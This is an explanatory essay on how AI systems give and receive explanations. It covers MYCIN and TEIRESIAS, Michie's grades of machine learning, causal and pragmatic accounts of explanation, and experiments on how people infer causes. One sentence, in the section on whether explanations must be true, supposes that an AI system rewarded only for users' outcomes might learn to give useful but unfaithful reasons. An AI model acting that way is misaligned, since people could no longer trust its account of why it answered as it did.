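# How AI systems give, receive and learn from explanations

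## What it means for people and machines to explain things to each other

An explanation answers a "why" question by stating what the thing explained depends on. People share much of what they know this way, as when a mechanic tells a car's owner why the brakes squeal. Computer programs that give advice have explained their conclusions since the 1970s. Current AI systems also receive explanations, because users who get a wrong answer often point out the mistake. Research on how machines give and receive explanations is mostly called explainable AI, and it draws on philosophy, psychology and linguistics. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, found a consensus among philosophers of science that explanations account for particular events by relating them to theories.

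### A wrong answer about a houseplant

Suppose a person describes a sick houseplant to an AI system and asks what to do. The system answers that the plant needs water, explaining that its leaves are yellow and drooping, as leaves are in dry soil. The person replies that the soil is soaking wet and that leaves also droop when roots rot.

For this exchange to be useful, the system has to produce an explanation, and the person has to understand it well enough to see where it goes wrong. The system then has to represent the person's reply in a form it can use in later answers. Finally, it has to change its beliefs about this plant, and perhaps about drooping leaves in general, by the right amount. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. For example, a system might register that the soil is wet but still recommend watering.

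The explainer gives an explanation and the listener receives it. The system is the explainer when it gives its reason and becomes the listener when the person replies.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the system's answer really depended on. Perhaps the system would have recommended water for any sick houseplant, because most of the advice in its training data does. The remark about drooping leaves would then be unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible, and a person who corrected it would be correcting something that played no part in the answer. Finding out whether an explanation is faithful takes experiments on the system. An explanation is intelligible if the intended listener can draw correct conclusions from it, so a faithful explanation full of botanical Latin could still be useless to the plant's owner.

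### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Probability theory gives a standard for how far the reply should move the listener. The probabilities that a listener gives to the possibilities before hearing something are the prior, and the probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. Write H for "the plant has had too much water" and E for the person's report that the soil is soaking wet:

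P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose the plant has had either too much water or too little, and the system starts with a probability of 0.2 for too much and 0.8 for too little. An owner who has overwatered a plant would report wet soil with probability 0.8, and an owner who has neglected it would do so with probability 0.05. If the owner reports wet soil, the posterior for too much water is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, so a one-sentence report reverses the diagnosis. If the system had reason to think that owners often misjudge their soil, and that those who neglect a plant would report wet soil with probability 0.4, the posterior would reach only a third.

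The claim that a language model has beliefs needs some defence, because the model is trained largely to predict the next piece of a text. One objection is that it may produce "the plant needs water" only because those words often follow a description of yellow leaves, with nothing inside the model that amounts to taking the statement as true. This objection is stronger when a model affirms a statement in one wording and denies it in another. The opposing view is that anything that plays the part of a belief is a belief, so a system believes a statement if the statement consistently guides what it does across many situations, even if this came from learning to predict words. Experiments can at least measure how consistently a given statement guides a given model.

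Here, a system believes a statement if it affirms the statement when asked and relies on it in its answers, with more or less confidence. A model that affirms that overwatering kills plants but then recommends more water for a plant in sodden soil does not have the belief in this sense. The definition applies whether or not the model has an inner life, and whether or not it computes with Bayes' rule, which serves here as a standard for judging how beliefs change.

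A language model can receive new information through its context or its weights. The context is the text the model is currently reading, including the conversation so far, and the weights are the numbers set by its training. The owner's remark about the soil enters the context, so the model can use it in its next answer. The remark doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation starts without it unless another program copies it in. A developer who wants every later conversation to benefit from the remark can train the model further, which changes the weights and may also change other answers.

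### Expert systems and their traces

In the 1970s and 1980s, most machines that explained themselves were expert systems, programs that applied a large number of if-then rules their builders had collected from specialists. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began in 1972, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. It used backward chaining, which means that it started with a question, looked for rules whose conclusions would help answer it, and then checked whether the conditions of those rules were met by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

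*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book on the project, describes how the program explained itself. Suppose one rule led from fact A to fact B, another led from B to C, and MYCIN prompted the doctor for A. If the doctor typed WHY, the program printed the rule from A to B. If the doctor typed WHY again, it printed the rule from B to C. The command HOW worked in the opposite direction and printed the rules that had established a fact. MYCIN needed only a list of the rules it had invoked to produce these explanations. They were almost guaranteed to be faithful because they were a record of the computation.

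Each rule also carried a certainty factor, which the team set by asking its medical experts, in effect, how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew the premises were true. A positive factor approximates [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)], the share of the doubt about conclusion h that evidence e removes. The rise from 0.2 to 0.8 in the plant example would give 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The team later conceded that its numbers mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it, and that its attempt to justify them with probability theory was flawed.

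### TEIRESIAS: an expert answers back

A companion program, TEIRESIAS, let an expert read MYCIN's reasoning and correct it. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) follows one session from start to finish. MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two bacteria missing from the list, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a form of *Proteus*.

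TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion, Rule 184. The rule applied to rod-shaped organisms with a particular staining pattern and oxygen tolerance whose category, or broader family, was unknown, and it gave *Pseudomonas* a certainty factor of 0.3. The expert accepted the rule but objected to its use here, because MYCIN should have been able to work out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS found two rules that could have concluded this and displayed them with the condition that had failed in each. The expert judged both rules correct and agreed that neither applied to this patient, which meant that the knowledge base was missing a rule.

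The expert typed in a rule: if the infection is primary bacteremia and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS relied on keywords and had almost no grammar, and it misread the two conditions as four, including one that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. But it also translated its stored version back into English, so the expert could see the errors and correct them clause by clause. TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with a summary of the existing rules on the same topic. Rules that mentioned the culture site and the infection usually also mentioned the organism's point of entry, so it proposed a clause about that, took the value (the gut) from the patient's record, and added the clause when the expert agreed.

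Then it reran the case, and the new list contained *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. One added rule had removed three errors, because knowing the category blocked Rule 184 and let another rule run that had failed before.

TEIRESIAS already let a person use a machine's explanation to correct it, and the correction then changed the machine's conclusions. The crudest part was how it revised beliefs. It checked the new rule for contradictory conditions and for its fit with neighbouring rules, but the expert made the final decision, and the system did not estimate how often experts are wrong.

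The session was also easier than real use would be. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so adding a single rule was guaranteed to fix it. He thought the one-rule-at-a-time method suited the late stages of building a knowledge base, when few rules are missing. The method assumed that MYCIN's way of reasoning was sound and that experts could follow it. TEIRESIAS also drew its expectations from the existing rules, so if those were wrong, it could "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

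### Why the early systems had limited success

*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN was never used on hospital wards. The team planned a trial there but never ran it, and retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, although studies had shown that the program made excellent decisions. A consultation took some 50 or 60 questions, doctors disliked typing, and they could not enter a fact until the program asked for it. Attempts to do without knowledge engineers, the specialists who translate an expert's knowledge into rules, were also largely unsuccessful. Experts in more complex fields seemed to have less time for the work.

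The explanations also had problems. A MYCIN rule from A to B might compress a longer chain, in which A leads to an unobservable A1, A1 to A2, and A2 to B. The rule was enough for diagnosis, but a student who asked why A pointed to B got the same rule again. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traced the justification for such rules to underlying models of disease, which the program did not contain. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, added that printed traces followed the layout of the knowledge base, repeated themselves, gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and took no account of what a user already knew. They were far more useful to a programmer looking for a bug than to the typical user. Gilbert proposed that the user and system work out an explanation together in dialogue, rather than the system handing over a finished one.

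### Michie's three grades

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), the British AI researcher Donald Michie added intelligibility to the user to the usual goals of machine learning, which were more accurate, more plentiful and cheaper information. He also wrote of a "human window". *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes this window as the range of what people can comprehend, given the brain's limits on computation and storage.

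In 1988 Michie sorted learning systems into three grades, each adding a requirement to the one before. Weak machine learning requires only that a system's predictions improve with more data, though a weak learner may still diagnose houseplants very accurately. Strong machine learning also requires the system to output what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a readable rule about leaves and soil. Ultra-strong machine learning requires the system to teach this rule to people, who must then do better than people who studied only the training data. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sums up this last requirement as communicative effectiveness. MYCIN's printouts had the symbolic form required for the strong grade, although the rules came from experts rather than data, but that form did not guarantee that people learned anything from them.

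For a long time few researchers followed this up. Accuracy was much easier to measure than comprehensibility, so later definitions of the field kept only accuracy, as Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Their own work supplied a measure of comprehensibility, which the *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) describes. The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new material after studying it briefly, without looking at it again. Comprehensibility in this sense depends on both the program and its readers, and researchers can test it without asking people whether they feel they understand.

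Explanations do not always help. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reported that a machine-learned theory outside the human window made people perform significantly worse than those who had learned unaided.

### What language models changed

Michie's grades concern messages from machine to person. Baskar and colleagues suggest adding a "machine window", a limit on what the machine can take in from a person, and they build a protocol for exchanges in both directions. One of their cases shows why both directions are needed. A program classified a chest X-ray as not Covid and gave reasons including a low probability of air-space opacification, a clouding of the lung. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a clouded area in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. Under their rules, this refutation counts as evidence that the radiologist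 found the explanation intelligible, but the rules do not specify what the program should do about it. A system like MYCIN could have used the objection only after someone had turned it into a rule.

A language model can take the radiologist's sentence as written and revise its answer in ordinary prose. This requires no keyword matching or knowledge engineer, so anyone who can write can now correct a machine. But language models lack a check that TEIRESIAS had. That program translated its stored rule back into English, and the same rule would govern the next diagnosis, so an expert who approved the wording had some assurance about the program's behaviour. A language model's paraphrase of a correction is more generated text, and the model's later answers may not follow it.

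Fluent conversation has long been a poor sign of understanding. The MYCIN team took its language techniques largely from ELIZA, a chat program of the 1960s. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes ELIZA as disarmingly natural in conversation but having no knowledge of its subject. A person may likewise find a fluent explanation convincing and be no better at the next case. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied Michie's test to explanations written by language models, measuring how well people performed on their own. Explanations from the models then available were not enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to find out next.

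## Why an explanation passes on more than an answer does

A person who hears that her houseplant has root rot learns one fact. If she hears that it has root rot because its pot has no drainage hole, she also learns that the missing hole made a difference. She can then work out that a pot with a hole would have helped, and check the pots of her other plants. She infers most of this herself from one short clause. Philosophers and psychologists have built formal accounts of how people draw such inferences, starting from what they believed beforehand.

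### Explaining as the removal of surprise

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1980 that an explanation has to be judged against what the listener knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) summarises his idea this way: a fact calls for explanation when the listener would have thought it improbable before learning it, and an explanation supplies information that would have made the fact less surprising if the listener had already had that information.

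They adapt one of his examples. When Alice comes home from a work trip, Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she answers, "I was just in Rome!" Bob can infer that it was sunny in Rome and that she spent time outdoors. The answer would puzzle him if he knew it had rained there all week, and he might learn little from it if he already knew where she had been.

Harding and colleagues put no probabilities on this case, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose Bob thought there was a 0.1 chance that Alice had been in Rome, a 0.5 chance that Rome was sunny and a 0.1 chance that she had visited a tanning salon, all independent. Alice would have a tan if she had been in Rome and it was sunny, or if she had gone to the salon. Before seeing her, Bob would have given a tan a probability of 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 0.145. Had he known she had been in Rome, he would have given it 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55. Her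 answer therefore meets Gärdenfors's condition.

Surprise does not fully explain when people ask "why", though. In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that ten coin tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails are as improbable as any other sequence of ten, about 0.1%, yet people are more likely to ask about them. People also ask why the sky is blue, even though they expect it to be blue.

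Another problem is that some information removes surprise without explaining anything. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. A listener who knew what the pills do, but not whether men can become pregnant, would find the outcome less surprising after hearing about the pills, even though they had nothing to do with it. To rule out such cases, an account of explanation needs some way to represent what depends on what.

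### Causal models

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for each variable that depends on others. In the Rome example, the variables are whether Alice was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, whether she went to a salon and whether she is tanned. The rule for the last variable is that she is tanned if she was in Rome and it was sunny, or if she went to the salon. Factors outside the model determine the other three variables, and the model assigns a probability to each combination of their values.

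The rules also cover things that did not happen. To find out what would have happened if Alice had stayed at home, we set "in Rome" to false, leave every other rule alone and recompute the tan. This operation is called an intervention. In Salmon's example, the man would still not be pregnant if an intervention took away his pills. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock hold that explaining something means enabling people to answer such questions about how things might have gone differently.

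An actual cause of an outcome is an event that contributed to it on a particular occasion. By the simplest test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. That test gives the wrong result if Alice sunbathed in Rome and also went to a tanning salon, because either one would have tanned her without the other. Under more refined definitions, the salon counts as a cause because it would have made the difference if she had not been in Rome. Philosophers disagree about the details, but most would count both the sun and the salon as causes.

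### Halpern and Pearl: explaining what the listener does not know

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl combined causal models with Gärdenfors's emphasis on the listener. They represent the listener's knowledge as a set of causal situations, each of which is a complete way that things might be. As Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, state the definition, an event explains a fact for a listener if it meets four conditions:

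1. The fact is true in every situation the listener considers possible.
2. In every such situation where the event happened, it was an actual cause of the fact.
3. No smaller part of the event would satisfy condition 2.
4. In at least one such situation, the event did not happen, so the listener did not already know of it.

The definition is stricter than ordinary usage. As far as Bob knows, Alice could have been in Rome while it rained and got her tan from the salon. In that case, being in Rome would not have caused the tan, so her answer fails condition 2. Halpern and Pearl also have a graded measure, the probability that a statement is an explanation given that it is true. With the numbers above, her answer would score 0.5 / 0.55, or 0.91. Harding and colleagues object that a statement could score 1 on this measure while being extremely unlikely to be true.

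They also give a counterexample to the requirement that the listener not already know of the event. A house burns down during a drought, and Bob asks why. He knows that the house had a thatched roof and that no rain had fallen, but not whether either causes fires. If the thatch was to blame, the best answer seems to be "because it had a thatched roof", which Bob already knew. A defender could say that the real explanation is the unspoken causal information that thatch can cause fires, but then it is unclear what the conditions about brevity and novelty add.

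### What a literal listener can work out

Harding and colleagues keep the causal models and drop most of the conditions. Explanations tend to be short and to tell the listener something new, but they argue that these tendencies follow from the ordinary aims of conversation. To show this, they use the rational speech act framework, a family of mathematical models of how people choose and interpret what they say, which grew out of the philosopher Paul Grice's work on how listeners infer more than a remark literally says.

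The framework begins with an imaginary listener who takes every remark at face value. Write w for a causal situation and m for the message:

P_literal(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × [1 if m is true in w, otherwise 0]

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener discards every situation in which the message is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. Explanations have their own rule for when a message is true. "She is tanned because she was in Rome" is true only in situations where being in Rome was an actual cause of the tan.

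Once Bob has seen the tan, five situations remain possible. The table gives his probability for each, using the numbers assumed earlier. It compares the bare statement "I was in Rome" with the explanation.

| In Rome | Sunny there | Went to salon | After seeing the tan | After "I was in Rome" | After "because I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
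| yes | no | yes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Alice's explanation leaves two possible situations, one fewer than the bare statement. It was sunny in both, so Bob becomes certain that it was sunny, although Alice never mentioned the weather. The bare statement would have raised his probability of sun only to 0.91. The difference comes entirely from the word "because", since being in Rome could not have caused a tan without sun.

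### A speaker who chooses what will help

Most events have many causes, and a speaker has to pick. Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener faces a decision and that the speaker wants it to go well. Each action a brings a reward R(a, w) in situation w. The literal listener picks actions with probability

π_literal(a | m) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of a, given P_literal)

where β measures how reliably he picks the best option. At zero he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes ever closer to always choosing the best. The value of a message is the reward the speaker can expect him to get:

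U(m, w) = Σ_a π_literal(a | m) × R(a, w)

The speaker then chooses among messages in the same noisy way, after subtracting what each costs to say and to understand:

P_speaker(m | w) ∝ exp(β_S × [U(m, w) − Cost(m)])

The main example continues the story of the fire. Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He thinks four causal structures are equally likely, and the payoffs are as follows.

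| Bob's choice | Only thatch causes fires | Only drought does | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that both are in fact needed. Alice can truthfully blame the thatch, which rules out "only drought", or the drought, which rules out "only thatch". Either explanation leaves Bob with three equally likely structures, so the two are equally informative about the truth, but they are not equally useful. Bob expects −1 from keeping his roof if Alice blames the thatch, but −1/3 if she blames the drought, because "only drought" is then still possible.

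When β is 1, the probability that he replaces the roof is 0.73 in the first case, 0.58 in the second, and 0.62 if Alice says nothing. The true remark about the drought therefore leaves him slightly worse off than silence would.

The example depends on Bob making mistakes. Harding and colleagues mostly let β go to infinity, so that the listener always takes the best option. With these payoffs, Bob would then expect −0.5 from keeping the roof even before hearing an explanation, and he would replace it whichever cause Alice named. A different prior fixes this. If Bob starts by giving "only drought" a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest equally, he expects +0.2 from keeping the roof. He then replaces it if Alice names the thatch and keeps it if she names the drought.

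The cost term accounts for the preference for short explanations. In another example, two roommates have both drunk Bob's milk, and he wants to confront whoever did it. Naming both gets him a reward of 1, and naming one gets him 0.5 on average. Alice should name both unless the extra cost to her is more than 0.5. This account weighs the effort saved by brevity against usefulness, whereas Halpern and Pearl make brevity a condition.

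### A listener who notices what the speaker left out

Real listeners also ask themselves why the speaker said this and not something else. The third figure in the framework, the pragmatic listener, does so by replacing the truth of the message with the probability that the speaker would have chosen it:

P_pragmatic(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × P_speaker(m | w)

Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one cause. He has also forgotten Charlie's birthday, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that this is a cause too. He should apologise for both if both matter, but only for being late if that is the sole cause, since mentioning the birthday would then make things worse. The right apology scores 1 and the wrong one scores −1. While Charlie is out of the room, Alice has time to name one cause.

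Alice says, "Because you were late." Taken literally, this doesn't help Bob work out which situation he is in, since lateness is a cause in both. But if the birthday had also mattered, Alice, being helpful, would have mentioned it so that he knew to apologise for both. Bob concludes that it did not matter and correctly apologises only for being late.

Harding and colleagues use this listener to define how good an explanation is:

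Goodness(m, w) = [expected reward after hearing m] − [expected reward with no explanation]

Both terms use the rewards of the actual situation. Without an explanation, Bob would have to guess, and his expected reward would be 0. After Alice's remark he gets 1, so the remark's goodness is 1, even though she cited a cause he already knew. A negative value would mean that she should have said nothing.

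The same reasoning can make a true explanation misleading. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. The explanation "because it is scarlet" is true, but a listener who expects the speaker to pick the most useful description will conclude that other shades of red would not have worked. If he is buying targets for a demonstration, he will buy only scarlet ones. "Because it is red" avoids this error and also lets him infer that blue targets would fail, since otherwise the speaker would have said "because it is coloured".

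### What people infer from "E because C"

Often the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener names one factor to change and wins a point if changing it would alter the outcome. Suppose that 20% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 80% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, which is 80% of the time, while changing the drought makes a difference only for the 20% of houses with thatched roofs. If either is enough to cause a fire, changing the roof makes a difference 20% of the time and changing the drought 80%. A helpful speaker should therefore name the rare cause when the outcome needed both and the common cause when either was enough.

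Earlier experiments found that people do tend to choose causes this way. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) tested whether listeners can work backwards from the cause a speaker chooses. In the paper's example, a flatmate needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and is weak in one of them. When she announces, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

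In the first experiment, 154 people learned how two causes combined and had to infer which one was unusual. Some watched an animation in which billiard balls A and B each had to pass a blocker before they could knock ball E through a gate. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In some versions both balls had to hit E, and in others one was enough. Other participants saw an office with a motion detector, where a boss had told one employee to come in and the other to stay away, so "unusual" meant breaking a rule. In every scene to be explained, both causes occurred. Participants first picked the better explanation. They then learned that a fictional observer, Ben, had explained a similar scene by naming one cause, and they moved a slider to show which version they thought he had seen.

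When an outcome needed both causes, 89% of participants named the unusual one themselves, compared with 32% when either was enough. Their inferences followed the same pattern. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that Ben's cause was the unusual one, they averaged 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough. Whether the unusual event was improbable or against the rules made no detectable difference.

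The second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the question. Participants knew which cause was unusual but not how the causes combined. They leaned towards "both were needed" when Ben named the unusual cause (74 on a scale of 100) and away from it when he named the usual one (27).

In this experiment, 87% of participants named the unusual cause when both causes were needed, and 33% did when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule, hearing the unusual cause should raise the probability that both were needed to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or 0.725, which is close to the 74 that participants gave. Kirfel and colleagues print a prediction of 0.275 for the usual cause, which would also match participants' rating, but their own inputs give 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. For the usual cause, participants therefore went in the right direction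 but drew a weaker conclusion than their own choices would justify, if the slider can be read as a probability at all.

People seem to have made these inferences by considering what they would have said themselves. In the second experiment, 80 participants followed the full pattern, naming the unusual cause when both were needed and the usual one when either was enough. Their slider positions shifted by 59 points depending on which cause Ben named, compared with only 31 points for the 44 participants who always named the unusual cause.

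The task made the inference easy. Participants knew that exactly two scenes were possible and that Ben had seen everything, and he had only two sentences to choose from. The analysis also left out the 27% and 33% of recruits who failed checks on their understanding or attention. The experiments show that people can extract this information from a single "because", but not how often they do so in everyday talk, where the alternatives are much less clear.

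### Are the explanatory facts out there anyway?

Many philosophers would regard all this as a study of communication rather than of explanation itself. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens holds that explanatory facts exist whether or not anyone communicates them. He allows that a philosopher might study the conventions of communication in order to see past them, as an astronomer might study how the atmosphere blurs the stars.

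Harding and colleagues accept part of this. On their account, whether thatch was a cause of the fire does not depend on Bob or on anything Alice says, and a "because" statement is false if it cites something that was not a cause. This rules out Salmon's pills as an explanation, however useful it might be to mention them. But they deny that causal facts are enough to tell a good explanation from a poor one. They take an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician explains a death in a road accident by multiple haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a defect in the brakes and a planner by tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right. If the physician had also witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, the haemorrhage would be a poor answer. The quality of an explanation therefore depends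 on the audience's need rather than the speaker's profession.

Harding and colleagues' reply is persuasive about why people prefer some causes to others, but it leaves much of Strevens's position unanswered. They rely on an existing definition of an actual cause and say that almost any will do, so they don't explain what causation is. Their account also has difficulty with science, because a researcher can look for an explanation without talking to anyone. They suggest that she is trying to become able to answer a hypothetical listener with aims like her own, but that sounds more like a result of finding an explanation than a description of the search.

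Their measure of goodness also doesn't require an explanation to be true. Suppose faulty wiring burned down the neighbour's house, but Bob would be safer without his thatched roof anyway. If the false explanation "because it was thatched" persuades him to replace a roof he would otherwise have kept, it scores better than giving no explanation. Anyone who wants explanations to be true has to require that separately. Similarly, an AI system rewarded only for how well its users do might learn to give useful reasons that are not faithful.

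The experiments also leave open why people favour an unusual cause over a normal one when an outcome needed both. Kirfel and colleagues note that listeners could infer just as much if everyone's preferences were reversed, so communication alone cannot explain the preference. A rival explanation is that unusual events make people think of how things normally go, which makes the causal role of those events easier to notice. If that is right, the benefit to listeners is a by-product of how people notice causes.

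### When the extra inferences go wrong

Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker knows everything relevant and wants only to help. They say later work could drop both assumptions, and it matters a great deal what happens when either fails.

If Alice is wrong about what tanned her, Bob's conclusion about the weather in Rome may be wrong too. A true explanation can also mislead, because what a listener should infer from an omission depends on what the speaker knows. Suppose Alice had never heard about the forgotten birthday. She would then blame Bob's lateness whether or not the birthday mattered, so he could infer nothing from her leaving it out. If Bob thinks there is an even chance that she knew, her explanation should raise his probability that lateness was the only cause from a half to two thirds. If he were sure she knew, he could be certain that it was.

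A speaker with other aims causes similar trouble. A roofer who wants to sell Bob a new roof will blame the thatch whether both causes were needed or either was enough, so Bob learns nothing about how they combine. If the roofer would blame the thatch even after a fire caused by drought alone, Bob learns nothing at all. An honest speaker with an unusual habit can also mislead. In the second experiment, 44 of 143 participants named the unusual cause regardless of how the causes combined. A listener who assumed that one of these participants followed the common pattern would conclude too often that both causes had been needed.

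Readers who bring these habits to an AI system's explanation will treat its choice of cause as informative. If the explanation is that a plant needs water because its leaves are drooping, they may infer that the system also considered the soil and found nothing worth mentioning. This inference is reasonable only if the system picks causes as a well-informed and helpful speaker would.

The explainer can also be wrong about what the listener knows. Chandra and colleagues asked 100 people to choose what a character called Alice should say when she leads Bob to a shop by an unexpected route and he asks why. In one scenario, Bob follows her east without comment and asks only when she turns south. Participants preferred Alice to say that she did not need cash rather than that one of the shops was closed, because Bob's earlier silence suggested that he already knew about the closed shop. If Alice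 misread him, she would correct a mistake he had not made and leave him still confused. A model in which the explainer works out the listener's mistake and corrects it fitted people's choices well across 15 scenarios, with an r² of 0.88 after excluding five participants. Ignoring the clues in Bob's earlier behaviour lowered the fit only to 0.86, so those clues mattered more in particular scenarios than overall.

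In the worst case, the explanation fits nothing the listener considers possible. If Bob is certain that it rained in Rome all week, "because I was in Rome" is false in every situation he considers possible, and the literal listener's formula gives no result because no probability remains to share out. Bob has to give up his belief about the weather or doubt Alice, and the formula doesn't determine which. Harding and colleagues also leave out explanations that mention something the listener has never thought of, because they assume that every situation the listener considers contains the same list of variables. They acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they add a variable to that list.

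## What makes a machine's explanation understandable, and whether it helps

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most researchers who built explaining machines had ignored work on how people explain things to each other and relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. He thought this a poor guide, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what ordinary users will find useful. After surveying more than 200 social science papers, he stressed that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect to hear one or two causes rather than all of them, and explain things in conversation, taking into account what the other person believes.

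### A spider, explained badly and well

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, by features such as the number of legs. Suppose it labels a picture as a spider and an entomologist asks why. The program could reply, "It has eight legs, eight eyes, no stinger, no compound eyes and no wings." Every item is true, but she has to work out which of the five matters to her question.

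Her question probably implies an alternative that she hasn't stated. If she expected a beetle, she wants to know why the program chose "spider" rather than "beetle". Miller calls the rejected alternative the foil. Mentioning the missing stinger would answer her question if she had expected a bee, but not if she expected a beetle, because beetles have no stinger either. A contrastive answer mentions only features that differ between the two candidates: "It has eight legs and eight eyes, and a beetle has six legs and two eyes."

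Even that may be more than she needs, since the legs alone are enough to rule out a beetle. She can easily count legs in a photograph, while the eyes may be a few dark pixels. "It has eight legs, and beetles have six" is therefore the better explanation.

Now suppose she replies that she can see only six legs. Repeating the answer would get the program nowhere. "The front pair is hard to see because it lies under the head" takes account of what she believes and gives her something to look for. (None of this guarantees that the program counted legs at all. A neat contrastive answer can still be unfaithful.)

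Some experimental evidence supports using contrast in machine explanations. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) describes a test from EQUAS, a DARPA project on explaining systems that answer questions about images. Members of the public learned to tell similar bird species apart, and some of them saw a contrastive explanation whenever they chose the wrong species. To explain why a bird was an Eared Grebe and not a Horned Grebe, the system took one picture of each species and searched for a small region in each, such that pasting the Horned Grebe's region over the Eared Grebe's would push the classifier towards "Horned Grebe". It then showed the learner both regions.

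A comparison group saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the classifier. Heat maps are a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its influence on the output. When learners later classified pictures from memory, they averaged 71.1% if they had seen no explanations, 74.3% if they had seen heat maps and 78.8% if they had seen the contrastive pairs. They were learning about birds, so their scores do not measure how well they understood the classifier.

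### Naming the cause that the listener can act on

When people explain an outcome that had two possible causes, they tend to name the rare cause if both were needed and the common one if either was enough. The experiments that first found this pattern did not make clear what the listener wanted the explanation for. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) gave the listener a definite purpose and varied it.

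The 590 participants played a game show with a partner. A blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange switch 20% of the time. In some versions of the game, a point depended on both switches being on, and in others either was enough. The team tried to win points in some versions and to avoid losing them in others. In the first round, both switches came on. The partner knew the rules but not the two probabilities, and was about to press a button that would affect one switch in the next round. The partner asked why the team had won or lost the point. Participants could name the blue switch, name the orange one, or say that both explanations were equally good. The two rules, two goals and three kinds of button made twelve conditions.

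The table shows the chance of avoiding a loss in the case where the team loses a point if both switches are on.

| What the button does | Used on the rare (orange) switch | Used on the common (blue) switch |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the switch off | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers its chance of coming on by 20 points | 1 | 0.88 |
| Sets its chance of coming on to 10% | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The first loss has the same causes in every row, but the most useful cause to mention changes from neither to orange to blue. If speakers want to guide the partner's action, their explanations should change in the same way.

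To predict the answers, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues combined usefulness with accuracy:

P(answer) ∝ exp(β × [λ × reward + (1 − λ) × accuracy])

The reward is what the partner can expect from acting on the switch the speaker names. "Equally good" gets the average of the two rewards. It also scores 1 for accuracy, because both switches were causes, while naming a single switch scores 0. The best fit had β = 3.51 and λ = 0.84. Suppose the team needs both switches on to win a point and the button turns a switch on. Acting on orange then wins 80% of the time and acting on blue wins 20%. The formula predicts that 53% of people will name orange, 9% will name blue and 38% will say "equally good".

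Across the conditions, the model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a version with usefulness alone and 0.47 for one with accuracy alone. The "accuracy" term is a weak proxy for truthfulness, because it only favours declining to choose, which people might do for other reasons. They declined more often when explaining than when picking a switch for themselves. But the rule about rare and common causes now looks like a special case of a broader pattern, in which the causes people prefer to mention depend on what the listener can do about them.

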